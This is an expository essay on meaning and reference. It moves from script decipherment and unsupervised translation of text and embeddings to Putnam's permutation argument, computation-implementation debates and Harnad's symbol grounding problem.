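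Shannon's arithmetic supports Hofstadter on long, patterned messages and the jukebox theory on short or random ones. But Hofstadter's argument depends on how much the finders would have in common, which we can test with human finders by looking at ancient scripts.

Scribes on Crete and in mainland Greece used Linear B, a script of about 90 syllable signs plus signs for goods, more than 3,000 years ago. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 without any translated text to work from. Alice Kober had already noticed sets of words with the same beginning and different endings, as in a language with grammatical cases. Ventris used such patterns to arrange the signs in a grid, grouping those that probably shared a consonant or a vowel, before he knew any of the sounds. He guessed that certain words found only on Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos. Those names gave him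 sounds for a few signs, the grid helped him work out others, and the resulting words were Greek. Soon afterwards, archaeologists published a tablet he had not used, which has the syllables *ti-ri-po* next to a picture of a three-legged cauldron.

Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B. Scholars can therefore pronounce many of its words, at least roughly, but nobody can read the language. The surviving texts contain about 7,400 signs, far more than the 28 letters needed to break a substitution cipher in English. *Ku-ro* is one of the few words whose meaning is fairly secure. It comes at the end of lists, before a number that is the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". Modern readers can work this out because they already know how to add, but they don't know any language that would let them read the rest of Linear A, as Greek let scholars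 read Linear B.

### Translation without parallel texts

Computers can now translate between some pairs of human languages after training on separate texts in each, with few or no matched translations. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when this is possible in principle, with sperm whales in mind. They define the correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. Where English has no words for what a whale communicates, she might say "(something about echolocation)".

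The learner has a collection of source texts, x₁ to xₘ, and a set of candidate translators. It also has a prior, ρ, which gives the probability that a piece of English would occur as a translation. A language model could supply one. The learner then chooses the translator f that makes its translations most plausible overall, by minimising

Σ log (1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)))

Suppose one candidate wrongly translates "reef" as "ocean basin". Any single sentence might still sound fine, but over many sentences its translations would keep placing sea turtles in the deep ocean, and a good prior would give that a low probability.

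Their worked example has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. *Eog* occurs with *siarc*, so it should be salmon, which leaves herring for *bennog*. These translations are roughly right, and the reasoning used no facts about fish beyond those in the English sentences. Someone who couldn't read English would only have exchanged one unknown word for another, as if looking up a word in a dictionary written in a foreign language.

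Goldwasser and colleagues extend the example to random networks in which each link is a fact such as "sharks eat salmon". They prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the share of wrong translations is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n and r are the numbers of things in the English and source networks, d is the average number of links per thing, and m is the number of source sentences. The agreement between the two networks, α, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). More text shrinks the second term but not the first. If two animals with the same pattern of links changed places, no number of sentences would reveal the swap. The remedy is a richer set of facts (a larger d) or closer agreement between the networks (a larger α).

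A second model assumes no structure in the source language, only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both languages. With enough source texts to draw on, the error is at most on the order of the number of bits needed to specify a translator, divided by the product of the number of texts and the proportion of shared nonsense. This bound closely resembles the unicity distance, with the translator as the key and the shared nonsense as the redundancy.

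These results allow unlimited computing time and rest on the strong assumptions that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior does not rule out its translations. The experiments confirm the mathematics on artificial languages, in one case with a source network of nine items and an English network of ten, but do not test it on whales. The paper also raises the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Fluency and consistency over millions of sentences would be good evidence of success, but they measure how well the output fits the prior.

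### Translating between embeddings

Two embedding models trained separately give the same text unrelated lists of numbers. For the models Granite and GTR, the average cosine between two embeddings of the same text is −0.03, so they are nearly at right angles. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system trained to translate between such lists without seeing any text embedded by both models.

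The translator was trained on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. One network maps both sets into a shared space and out again. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the first is trained to produce translations that the second misclassifies. Three further constraints keep the translations faithful. An embedding should come out unchanged after passing through the shared space and back into its own model's space. It should also come out unchanged after being translated into the other model's space and back. Texts whose embeddings were close together before translation should remain close afterwards.

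Each test batch held 8,192 passages, and a translation counted as correct if the real embedding nearest to it belonged to the right passage. Translations from Granite to GTR were correct 99 per cent of the time. Between text models from different families, the success rate was 82 to 100 per cent, while untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. Some pairs of models built on the same earlier network, BERT, already matched almost perfectly without translation, so their high scores are weaker evidence.

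The system performed worse on less familiar material. It had learned from Wikipedia passages and search queries, and on medical records its success rate between different model families ranged from 60 per cent down to 1 per cent. The rate ranged from 72 per cent to zero for translations to and from CLIP, a model that learned from images as well as text. For one pair of models, increasing the number of embeddings from the first model from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the success rate from 1 per cent to 81 per cent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

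Jha and colleagues present this partly as a security problem, since someone who stole only the embeddings of documents could learn what the documents were about. They translated embeddings of company emails into the space of a known model, then used an existing tool to turn the results back into text. Using a language model as judge, they found that, for the best pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed some information from 80 per cent of a sample of 50 emails. The reconstructions were rough, but an email about an expense report came out as one about an expense statement.

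### Do all models arrive at the same map?

Jha and colleagues started from a bolder conjecture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a large enough model could recover that world from either. If this is right, a language model could acquire some connection to the visual world without seeing an image.

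The hypothesis has a mathematical argument behind it, for an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and no two events share either. How often two events occur close together is then the same whether one counts pictures or descriptions. Some learning methods produce embeddings whose similarity matches, up to a constant, the quantity

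log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text would arrive at the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. They expect the models to align only as far as the pictures and sentences contain the same information.

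*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks were more similar to each other than the weak ones were. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, it found the image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's ten nearest according to a language model, and measured the fraction that the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap only reached 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

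In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can score higher on alignment for reasons unrelated to the world. Under some measures, embeddings with more numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also report the best match among pairs of layers, so models with more layers have more chances to score well. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between alignment and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for overlap between nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to which, though not on the distances between them.

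Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might now find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between images and text held steady. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

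Koepke and colleagues also suggest why local agreement survived in Gröger and colleagues' test. That test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1 per cent of the collection, so it was coarse too. Together, the results support a shared map of broad categories, such as cars, dogs and buildings, but not the claim that models trained on text learn the same detailed picture of the world as models trained on images.

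Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about, because of the disjunction problem. The drinks machine, for example, enters the same state for quarters and balboas, so the correlation fits "a quarter is here" no better than "a quarter or a balboa is here". Even if two models' similarities matched perfectly, the match would not determine what their representations are about.

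The comparisons of images with captions also relied on people who had already matched them, so they measure similarity and do not show that anyone could find the matches from the two sets alone. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to do this in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* by searching for the pairing of image and text embeddings that best preserved the similarities within each set. In many cases they found real matches, and they used the method to build an image classifier that did better than chance without any labelled images. Koepke and colleagues note that the experiments used restricted collections, such as one with 100 categories of object. The researchers could also tell from the matches what was in the pictures only because they could read the words.

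Every successful decoding here depended on a second structure that somebody already understood. If a thief stole two databases of embeddings, each from a model that nobody could identify, a system like vec2vec might learn to translate between them, since it trains on embeddings alone. The thief would then know which entries in one database resembled which in the other, but not whether any of them was about an expense report. Jha and colleagues could find that out because they had a model they could give English sentences to.

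## Whether structure alone can fix what words refer to

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that no amount of text can settle by itself what its words refer to. His reason was that even a theory made up of all the true sentences would stay true under many different ways of assigning things to its words.

### Three objects, two names and one predicate

A very small language can show how this works. Its world contains a cat, a dog and a kettle. It has two names, "Tom" and "Rex", one predicate, "purrs", and logical words such as "not", "and", "something" and "everything". An interpretation gives each name an object and gives the predicate the set of objects it is true of. In the usual interpretation, Tom is the cat, Rex is the dog, and only the cat purrs.

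A permutation of the objects gives each one a replacement, with no two sharing the same one. For example, the dog replaces the cat, the kettle replaces the dog, and the cat replaces the kettle. Applying this permutation to the usual interpretation gives a new one, with each object's replacement wherever that object appeared.

| | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
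| "Rex" | the dog | the kettle |
| "purrs" | true of the cat only | true of the dog only |
| "Tom purrs" | true | true |
| "Rex purrs" | false | false |
| "Something purrs" | true | true |
| "Everything purrs" | false | false |
| "Something other than Tom and Rex purrs" | false (it is the kettle) | false (it is the cat) |

Both names and the predicate have changed their reference, but every sentence has kept its truth value. To see that this holds for all the sentences of the language, write π(x) for the replacement of x, and P for the set of things that purr in the usual interpretation. The shuffled set is then {π(y) : y ∈ P}, and

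π(x) ∈ {π(y) : y ∈ P} exactly when x ∈ P

because no two objects have the same replacement. Simple sentences like "Tom purrs" therefore keep their truth values. "Not" and "and" depend only on whether the parts of a sentence are true. "Something" and "everything" range over all three objects, and a shuffle neither adds nor removes any. Longer sentences therefore keep their truth values too.

There are six ways to arrange three objects, counting the original, and each gives a different interpretation that makes the same sentences true. With ten objects, each with its own name, there are 3,628,800.

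In the shuffled interpretation, "purrs" doesn't mean purring, so the fact that dogs don't purr doesn't count against it. Adding "No dog purrs" to the text wouldn't rule it out either, because "dog" would apply to the kettle, which is outside the shuffled set, and the new sentence would also be true.

Sentences about what could have happened do not fix what words refer to either. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) summarises an example from Putnam's book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that uses two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they refer to cats and mats. In all other situations, both refer to quarks. Assuming that no quark is ever on another quark, "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the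 same possible situations as "A cat is on a mat". But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, the starred sentence is about cherries.

Everyday language has a milder freedom of this kind. Abbott and Hauser point out that "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same circumstances, although the corresponding parts differ in meaning. Other English sentences settle what "taller" and "shorter" mean, but in Putnam's cases the shuffle changes the interpretation of those sentences too.

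Putnam's argument grew out of an older puzzle about sets. Mathematicians can prove from the standard axioms of set theory that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. But by a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, if those axioms have any interpretation, they have one with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. The two results are consistent because, in the small interpretation, "there are more real numbers" means only that none of its objects is a one-to-one pairing of the two kinds of number, and such a pairing may exist outside it. So the axioms do not determine how many things they are about, even though they seem to be about enormous collections.

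Putnam supposed that the text was also consistent with the correct value of every measurable quantity, at every place and time anyone could specify. Interpretations would have to agree on those values, but they could still differ on every term the values left open.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related problem half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the world beyond their own perceptions. For example, when someone hears a series of rising notes, the causes presumably form a series too, but the listener cannot know what those causes are like in themselves.

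Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first made the idea of structure precise. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that whenever members of either system are related, their counterparts in the other are too. For instance, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between every two who know each other has the same structure as the group's network of acquaintances.

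Any collection of the right size can be given any structure. Suppose that Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Carl, and Carl knows Dora, with no other acquaintances among them. If we number four spoons and define a relation that holds between spoons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and no others, the spoons have the same structure as the four people, but all we have learned about the spoons is that there are four. Likewise, if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

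Newman pointed out that a real relation can link the same pairs as one that is only a list, so it is not enough to object that the relation between the spoons is only a list. His example has four objects called a, α, β and γ. A relation that links a to each of the other three, and nothing else, could be just a list. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Russell would then have to say that the world's structure comes from an important relation. But if people know only which things the relations link, they have no basis for calling one relation more important than another. Newman concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, and suggested nearness in the chain of causes.

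A claim about structure is much more informative when it specifies the relation. "Acquaintance links these four people in a chain", for example, could easily be false. Readers of Linear A learned something from the position of *ku-ro* because they recognised that the numbers next to it were related by addition. Similarly, we learn almost nothing from the fact that distances between colour words in an embedding match some relation among colours, but much more if they match how similar people find the colours, which an experimenter can test. The experimenter has to get those judgements from people, since the embedding does not contain them.

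### Gavagai

Even when speaker and listener can see the same things, it may not be clear what a word refers to. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing at any of these means pointing at all of them.

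The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the words for "the same". If the linguist takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part rather than a rabbit, translating "the same" differently can make the speaker's answers fit equally well. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate their words differently.

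Quine later used a real example from Japanese, where people count with a number word, a classifier and a noun. The noun might refer to individual animals, or to an undivided stock of them, as "cattle" does in "five head of cattle". Abbott and Hauser reply that other evidence from Japanese shows that the classifier belongs with the number word, and they think this settles the noun's meaning. More text can therefore remove some ambiguities, provided the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. Such evidence can't rule out a permutation, because a permutation preserves every sentence's grammar and truth value.

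### Causes and natural kinds

In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam considered a theory that passed every possible test. Some interpretation would make it true, and he argued that if nothing favours a different interpretation, it makes no sense to say that the theory might still be false. Lewis found this conclusion incredible. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), which credits Newman with anticipating the argument, he inferred that something other than the truth of our sentences must constrain what words refer to.

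Causation is an obvious candidate for what fixes reference. On this view, "Tom" refers to the cat because the cat, not the dog, led people to start using the name. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "Tom caused people to use the name 'Tom'" to the small language. A shuffle can still replace the cat with the dog while leaving the people and the names in place. "Caused" then stands for a relation that links the dog to the use of the name, and the new sentence is still true. Putnam wrote that how "causes" refers is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does.

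Lewis answered that this confuses two requirements. The first is that an interpretation should make the sentences of the causal theory true, which a shuffled interpretation can do. The second is that the interpretation should conform to the theory, so that the thing assigned to "Tom" actually caused people to use the name. The dog fails the second requirement, whether or not anyone has ever written a sentence about causes. Putnam can go on asking what the words of Lewis's answer refer to. Lewis admitted that nobody could win an argument against someone who keeps doing this, but he held that a view can be true even if its defender cannot win the argument.

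For bit strings, both views have a point. Writing a causal theory into a file doesn't settle what its words refer to, because the referents can be shuffled for the added sentences as well as the old ones. The actual causes do narrow down the interpretation, but they are part of the file's history, not its contents. Two identical files could have different histories, and their words could then refer to different things.

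Lewis preferred a constraint on the referents. Most things and classes in the world are arbitrary, like his example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are better candidates for reference. This is a matter of degree, so silver things are a better class than metal things, and metal things are a better class than green things. The fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, rank highest. Cats and pencils rank lower because defining them in terms of physics would take a long definition, and a random collection ranks lower still because its definition would be far longer. The correct interpretation best balances making the text true against choosing natural referents.

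In the three-object language this constraint has no effect, because a set containing only a dog is as natural as one containing only a cat. It can matter in a richer language. Suppose there were equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a shuffle swapped each cat with a different dog. "Cat" would then refer to dogs, which are also a natural class. But "is heavier than" would hold between two dogs whenever the cat swapped with the first was heavier than the cat swapped with the second. That relation is unnatural because it has little to do with the dogs' own weights, so the shuffled interpretation would meet the constraint less well than the usual one.

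Lewis adds to the string a ranking of all the things it could refer to, by how natural they are. Unlike a causal history, this ranking is the same for every text. A learner who had it could look for the best interpretation much as a codebreaker looks for a key that gives plausible English. But the learner would have to get the ranking from somewhere, and it wouldn't settle every case. Lewis thought that rabbit parts might be only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. Putnam called the idea of such privileged classes "spooky", and Lewis replied that physics already sets out to discover them.

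Putnam's own solution, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, was to treat understanding a sentence as knowing how to verify it, so nobody has to single out the right interpretation first. Understanding then requires an ability as well as the string. For a mathematical theorem, this is the ability to recognise a proof, which may itself be a string of symbols, while for "I see a cow" it includes the ability to see.

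### Does a rock run every program?

Putnam pointed out in *Models and Reality* that a program refers only to what is inside the computer, and asked how it could refer to anything outside. This problem applies even to a running program, which may seem to be in a better position than a text because its states cause one another. Later, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that the physical facts do not even determine which program something is running. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, arguing that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

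Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is a simple model of a computer, with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. One example uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. If its states during the seven minutes are s₁ to s₇, we can map s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

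Chalmers objects that the mapping only describes what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To run a program, a system must also satisfy counterfactual conditions. It must be true that the system would still have gone from state A to state B if a cloud had passed over the sun, and that it would have followed the program's rules for states C and D if those states had come up. Putnam's mapping does not guarantee either condition.

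Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the system contains a clock, meaning any part that always goes through the same series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever it is set. The clock makes the order of states reliable, and other dial settings provide starting points for states that the actual run never reached. With a suitable mapping, such a system runs every automaton that takes no input, counterfactuals included. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind.

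Adding input and output helps less than one might expect. Suppose one machine always prints 0, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime but also prints 0 every time. If the first machine has a dial and records all its inputs, its states can be mapped onto those of the second. The first machine then counts as testing for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

Chalmers describes a program's state as a list of components, and his most important requirement is that each component correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another as the program's rules require in every combination of states, including combinations that never occur. A rock or a wall has many parts, but they almost certainly don't interact the way the parts of a word processor do.

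Some false cases still pass this test, though only enormous ones. They require every component to record the previous state of every other component. A system with three components would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers is satisfied that nothing like this could exist, but he leaves open how to rule it out in principle.

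The claim that a rock runs every program therefore fails if running a program requires the right counterfactuals and the right interactions between parts. These requirements do not rule out the weaker claim in Bishop's (2002) *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, any such open system goes through the series of states a given automaton actually visits. Chalmers grants that Putnam's construction does this much, but he and Bishop disagree about whether states that never occur can matter.

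### One computation, many readings

Even a system that meets Chalmers's conditions may be running more than one program. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) describes a small device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer moves for only one of the four combinations of knob and switch. If we label both positions in that combination "true", and the moved pointer "true" as well, the device computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are. If we swap "true" and "false" everywhere, it computes OR, since its output is false only when both inputs are. Nothing in the device makes one set of labels more correct than the other.

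Chalmers's reply leaves this ambiguity intact. The labels go on one part at a time, so the regions remain separate, and the device would behave correctly under either reading for all four combinations. Chalmers accepts that a single system can run several programs at once, and that this might even produce more than one mind. Shagrir argues that the other available theories of what it takes to run a program also allow one system to run several complex automata at once.

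Stoica also proves a stronger result, using a permutation much like Putnam's. It applies to a computer that keeps its input in memory and contains a clock that never repeats a reading. Two runs that start from different inputs never reach the same state, so one can swap them from beginning to end and the computer's rule for moving from each state to the next still holds. Under the new interpretation, the final state for one input counts as the final state for another. Because the swap covers all possible inputs, it also preserves the counterfactuals about what the computer would have done with a different input.

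In a demonstration, Stoica's program checks one way of dividing a list of numbers, such as coin values, into two groups with equal totals. The division it checks leaves one group empty, so it obviously fails. A mathematical transformation then converts this result into the result for any other division, including an equal one if one exists. But the transformation uses the coin values, and Stoica grants that it is equivalent to undoing the calculation and redoing it for the other division. As with the keys that turned one string into both YES and NOT, much of the answer comes from the rule for reading the result.

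Most of these swaps would fail Chalmers's test because they scramble the computer's parts together. Stoica objects that the test is too strict. If a machine's parts had to match the parts of the program it runs, no machine could simulate another with more internal states than its own, yet computers routinely do this. Chalmers had already suggested handling a similar problem with computer memory in two steps, first showing that the machine runs some program in the strict sense, then showing mathematically that this program carries out another. That would allow ordinary simulation, but Chalmers doesn't specify which mathematical relations are acceptable. If every relation were acceptable, Stoica's swaps would count again.

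Stoica concludes from this ambiguity that a computer cannot unambiguously think of a number. That conclusion depends on treating every reading as equally good, and most readings fail Chalmers's test. But the test concerns how a machine's parts affect one another, so passing it doesn't determine what the machine's states are about. The same spreadsheet, with identical numbers in every cell, could count votes in one office and sheep in another.

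## The symbol grounding problem

The people in those two offices know whether the spreadsheet counts votes or sheep, but the program does the same sums either way. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could have meaning without people to interpret them. He was writing about symbol systems, in which rules combine and rearrange tokens purely by their shapes. People can interpret the resulting strings as statements about the world, but the rules work equally well without an interpretation. Many cognitive scientists at the time thought that the mind was a symbol system. Harnad argued that if they were right, something other than more symbols had to explain why people's thoughts mean anything.

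### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad illustrated the problem with Searle's Chinese room and with an English speaker who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary defines each word using only other Chinese words, so looking them up never leads to anything the learner understands. Harnad thought learning Chinese this way would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since codebreakers and scholars of ancient scripts have done something similar. They succeeded because they already had a language and knew about the world. Ventris, for example, used Greek and the names of Cretan towns to decipher Linear B.

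Harnad considered this task impossible for a learner with no first language, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic mind. He added that also reading all of Chinese literature would not help. Putnam's permutations support him about reference, because more sentences do not rule out the shuffled interpretations. But they don't show that such a learner could never use the words correctly, and language models, which begin training with no language, now write fluent Chinese.

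Harnad thought that people who proposed grounding symbols by connecting the system to cameras and other instruments underestimated the job, since picking out the things that symbols refer to may be most of what a mind does. He also limited the problem to attempts to explain minds. An automated dictionary can be useful even if its symbols have no meaning of their own. But he suspected that grounding would improve machines' performance too, especially in robotics and vision.

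### How few words have to come from outside

A reader who already knows enough of the words in a dictionary can learn the rest by looking them up. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words the reader has to know first. It represents the dictionary as a directed graph, a network with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines.

Here is a complete, if crude, dictionary of six words:

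| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes |
| horse | an animal with a mane |
| animal | a horse or something like one |
| mane | something on a horse |
| stripe | a line on something |
| line | something like a stripe |

Assume the reader knows the small grammatical words, such as "with" and "something", but none of the six. The reader needs "animal" to learn "horse" and "horse" to learn "animal". "Horse" and "mane" form another loop, as do "stripe" and "line". A reader who knows no word in a loop can't learn one by looking words up, so the reader must learn at least one word from each loop in some other way.

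One word is never enough here, because the loop of "horse" and "mane" shares no word with the loop of "stripe" and "line". Two words can be enough. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripe" from experience can look up "animal", "mane" and "line", and then "zebra". "Horse" and "line" would also work, but "mane" and "stripe" would not, because the reader would still need "animal" to learn "horse" and "horse" to learn "animal".

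The same rule applies to a dictionary of any size. If a reader knows at least one word from every loop, there are no loops among the unknown words, so at least one unknown word has a definition containing only known ones. The reader learns that word and looks for the next. Mathematicians call a set that includes a word from every loop a feedback vertex set. Every known method of finding the smallest one can take an impractically long time on a large graph. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) describes this computing time as a major difficulty for research on dictionaries.

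Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) applied the method to four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*. They repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, like "zebra" in the example, until there were no more to remove. Roughly a tenth of each dictionary was left, which they called the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others.

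| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Even after several days of computing, the sets found for WordNet and Webster were only close to the smallest possible. In all four dictionaries, the set was about 1.5 per cent of the words or slightly less. Each dictionary has a huge number of different sets of the same minimum size. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries intended to define everything with 2,000 common words. They did not quite keep to this, but a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough.

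These figures probably understate what a reader would need. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word, and they ignored word order and small grammatical words. In the six-word dictionary, "animal" and "mane" could be swapped without altering the graph, because only the words "like" and "on" distinguish their definitions. A reader who knew the 373 words would still need to know what "not" means, and that "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog".

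### From horses and stripes to zebras

Harnad proposed that people learn the first words through their senses, and described a machine that might do the same. It would begin with sensory images. When a horse casts a shape on the retina, for example, the machine would keep a copy that preserves the shape. By laying such copies over one another, it could tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are, without knowing that either is a horse.

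To recognise a horse, the system has to learn which features reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. Copies alone are not enough, because there are endlessly many of them and the images of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. Harnad expected a neural network to learn these features by trial and error. The network outputs a name, receives feedback on whether it is right, and adjusts its weights. This training produces a detector for horses, to which the system can attach the name "horse".

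Harnad did not think that the name had a meaning yet, because a system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears is only sorting things. The name becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names to make statements. If the system can also detect stripes, it can store the description "zebra" = "horse" and "stripes", and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from the other two names. Harnad pointed out that the entry for "zebra" in a Chinese dictionary is "striped horse". A learner who could already recognise horses and stripes, and knew the Chinese words for them, could therefore understand that entry without looking up more definitions.

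He insisted only that some names must be basic, not that "horse" was one of them. Detectors can also improve. People might first pick out gold as a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold and have to look for better features. They would still use "gold" for what they had been trying to pick out all along.

Some philosophers objected that the members of a category, such as Wittgenstein's example of games, often have no features in common. Harnad replied that people can sort things by looking at them, so their senses must supply enough information to do so, and that nobody had yet looked for the features properly. Neural networks have since learned to recognise horses in photographs, which supports his view for categories with a visible shape. He allowed that the mind might rely on descriptions for more abstract categories.

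Like the drinks machine, the detectors face the disjunction problem. A horse detector may respond to a good painting of a horse, or to a mule in poor light. Harnad would call these responses mistakes, but nothing in them shows that they are. His test for a grounded system was whether it could tell apart, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, but anyone applying the test must already know what those things are.

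### Robots that invent their own words

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) reviewed eight proposed solutions against a condition they called zero semantical commitment. A designer may give a system senses, computing power and the ability to act, but may not build in any meanings or supply them ready-made from outside. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that none of the eight proposals met this condition. The difficulty for Harnad's proposal is that his network needs feedback on whether "horse" was the right name, and whoever provides the feedback has to know what "horse" means.

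The computer scientist Luc Steels built robots that avoid this difficulty. Two robots with cameras look at the same scene. One chooses an object, finds a category that separates it from the others, such as a range of colours, and says a word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The other robot uses the word to pick an object and points to it. If it is wrong, the first robot points to the right one, and both adjust their words and categories. After many rounds with changing partners, a population of robots shares a vocabulary that nobody programmed. In 2008 Steels published a chapter titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?"

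The robots' words owe less to their designers than the names in Harnad's scheme do. But the designers still decided that the robots should try to agree on an object, and what would count as success. The robots also have no use for the words outside the game, whereas a child who says "water" often wants some. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, compares Steels's approach with Taddeo and Floridi's and suggests rethinking the problem with more attention to a system's goals. Müller also argues that no solution could satisfy the condition of zero semantical commitment, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later one, which starts from a system's own actions. The condition seems too strict if it rules out all outside help. Children get their basic wants from evolution and most of their words from adults, and few people would conclude that their words mean nothing.

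### Whether the connection must be sensory

Harnad and his colleagues accepted that people do not learn every word directly from experience. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues discuss the word "Schadenfreude", which means glee at another's misfortune. Someone can teach "glee" by pointing to people who are and aren't gleeful, but learners are more likely to get "another" and "misfortune" from definitions. This fits Harnad's theory as long as the definitions eventually lead back to words that people learn through their senses.

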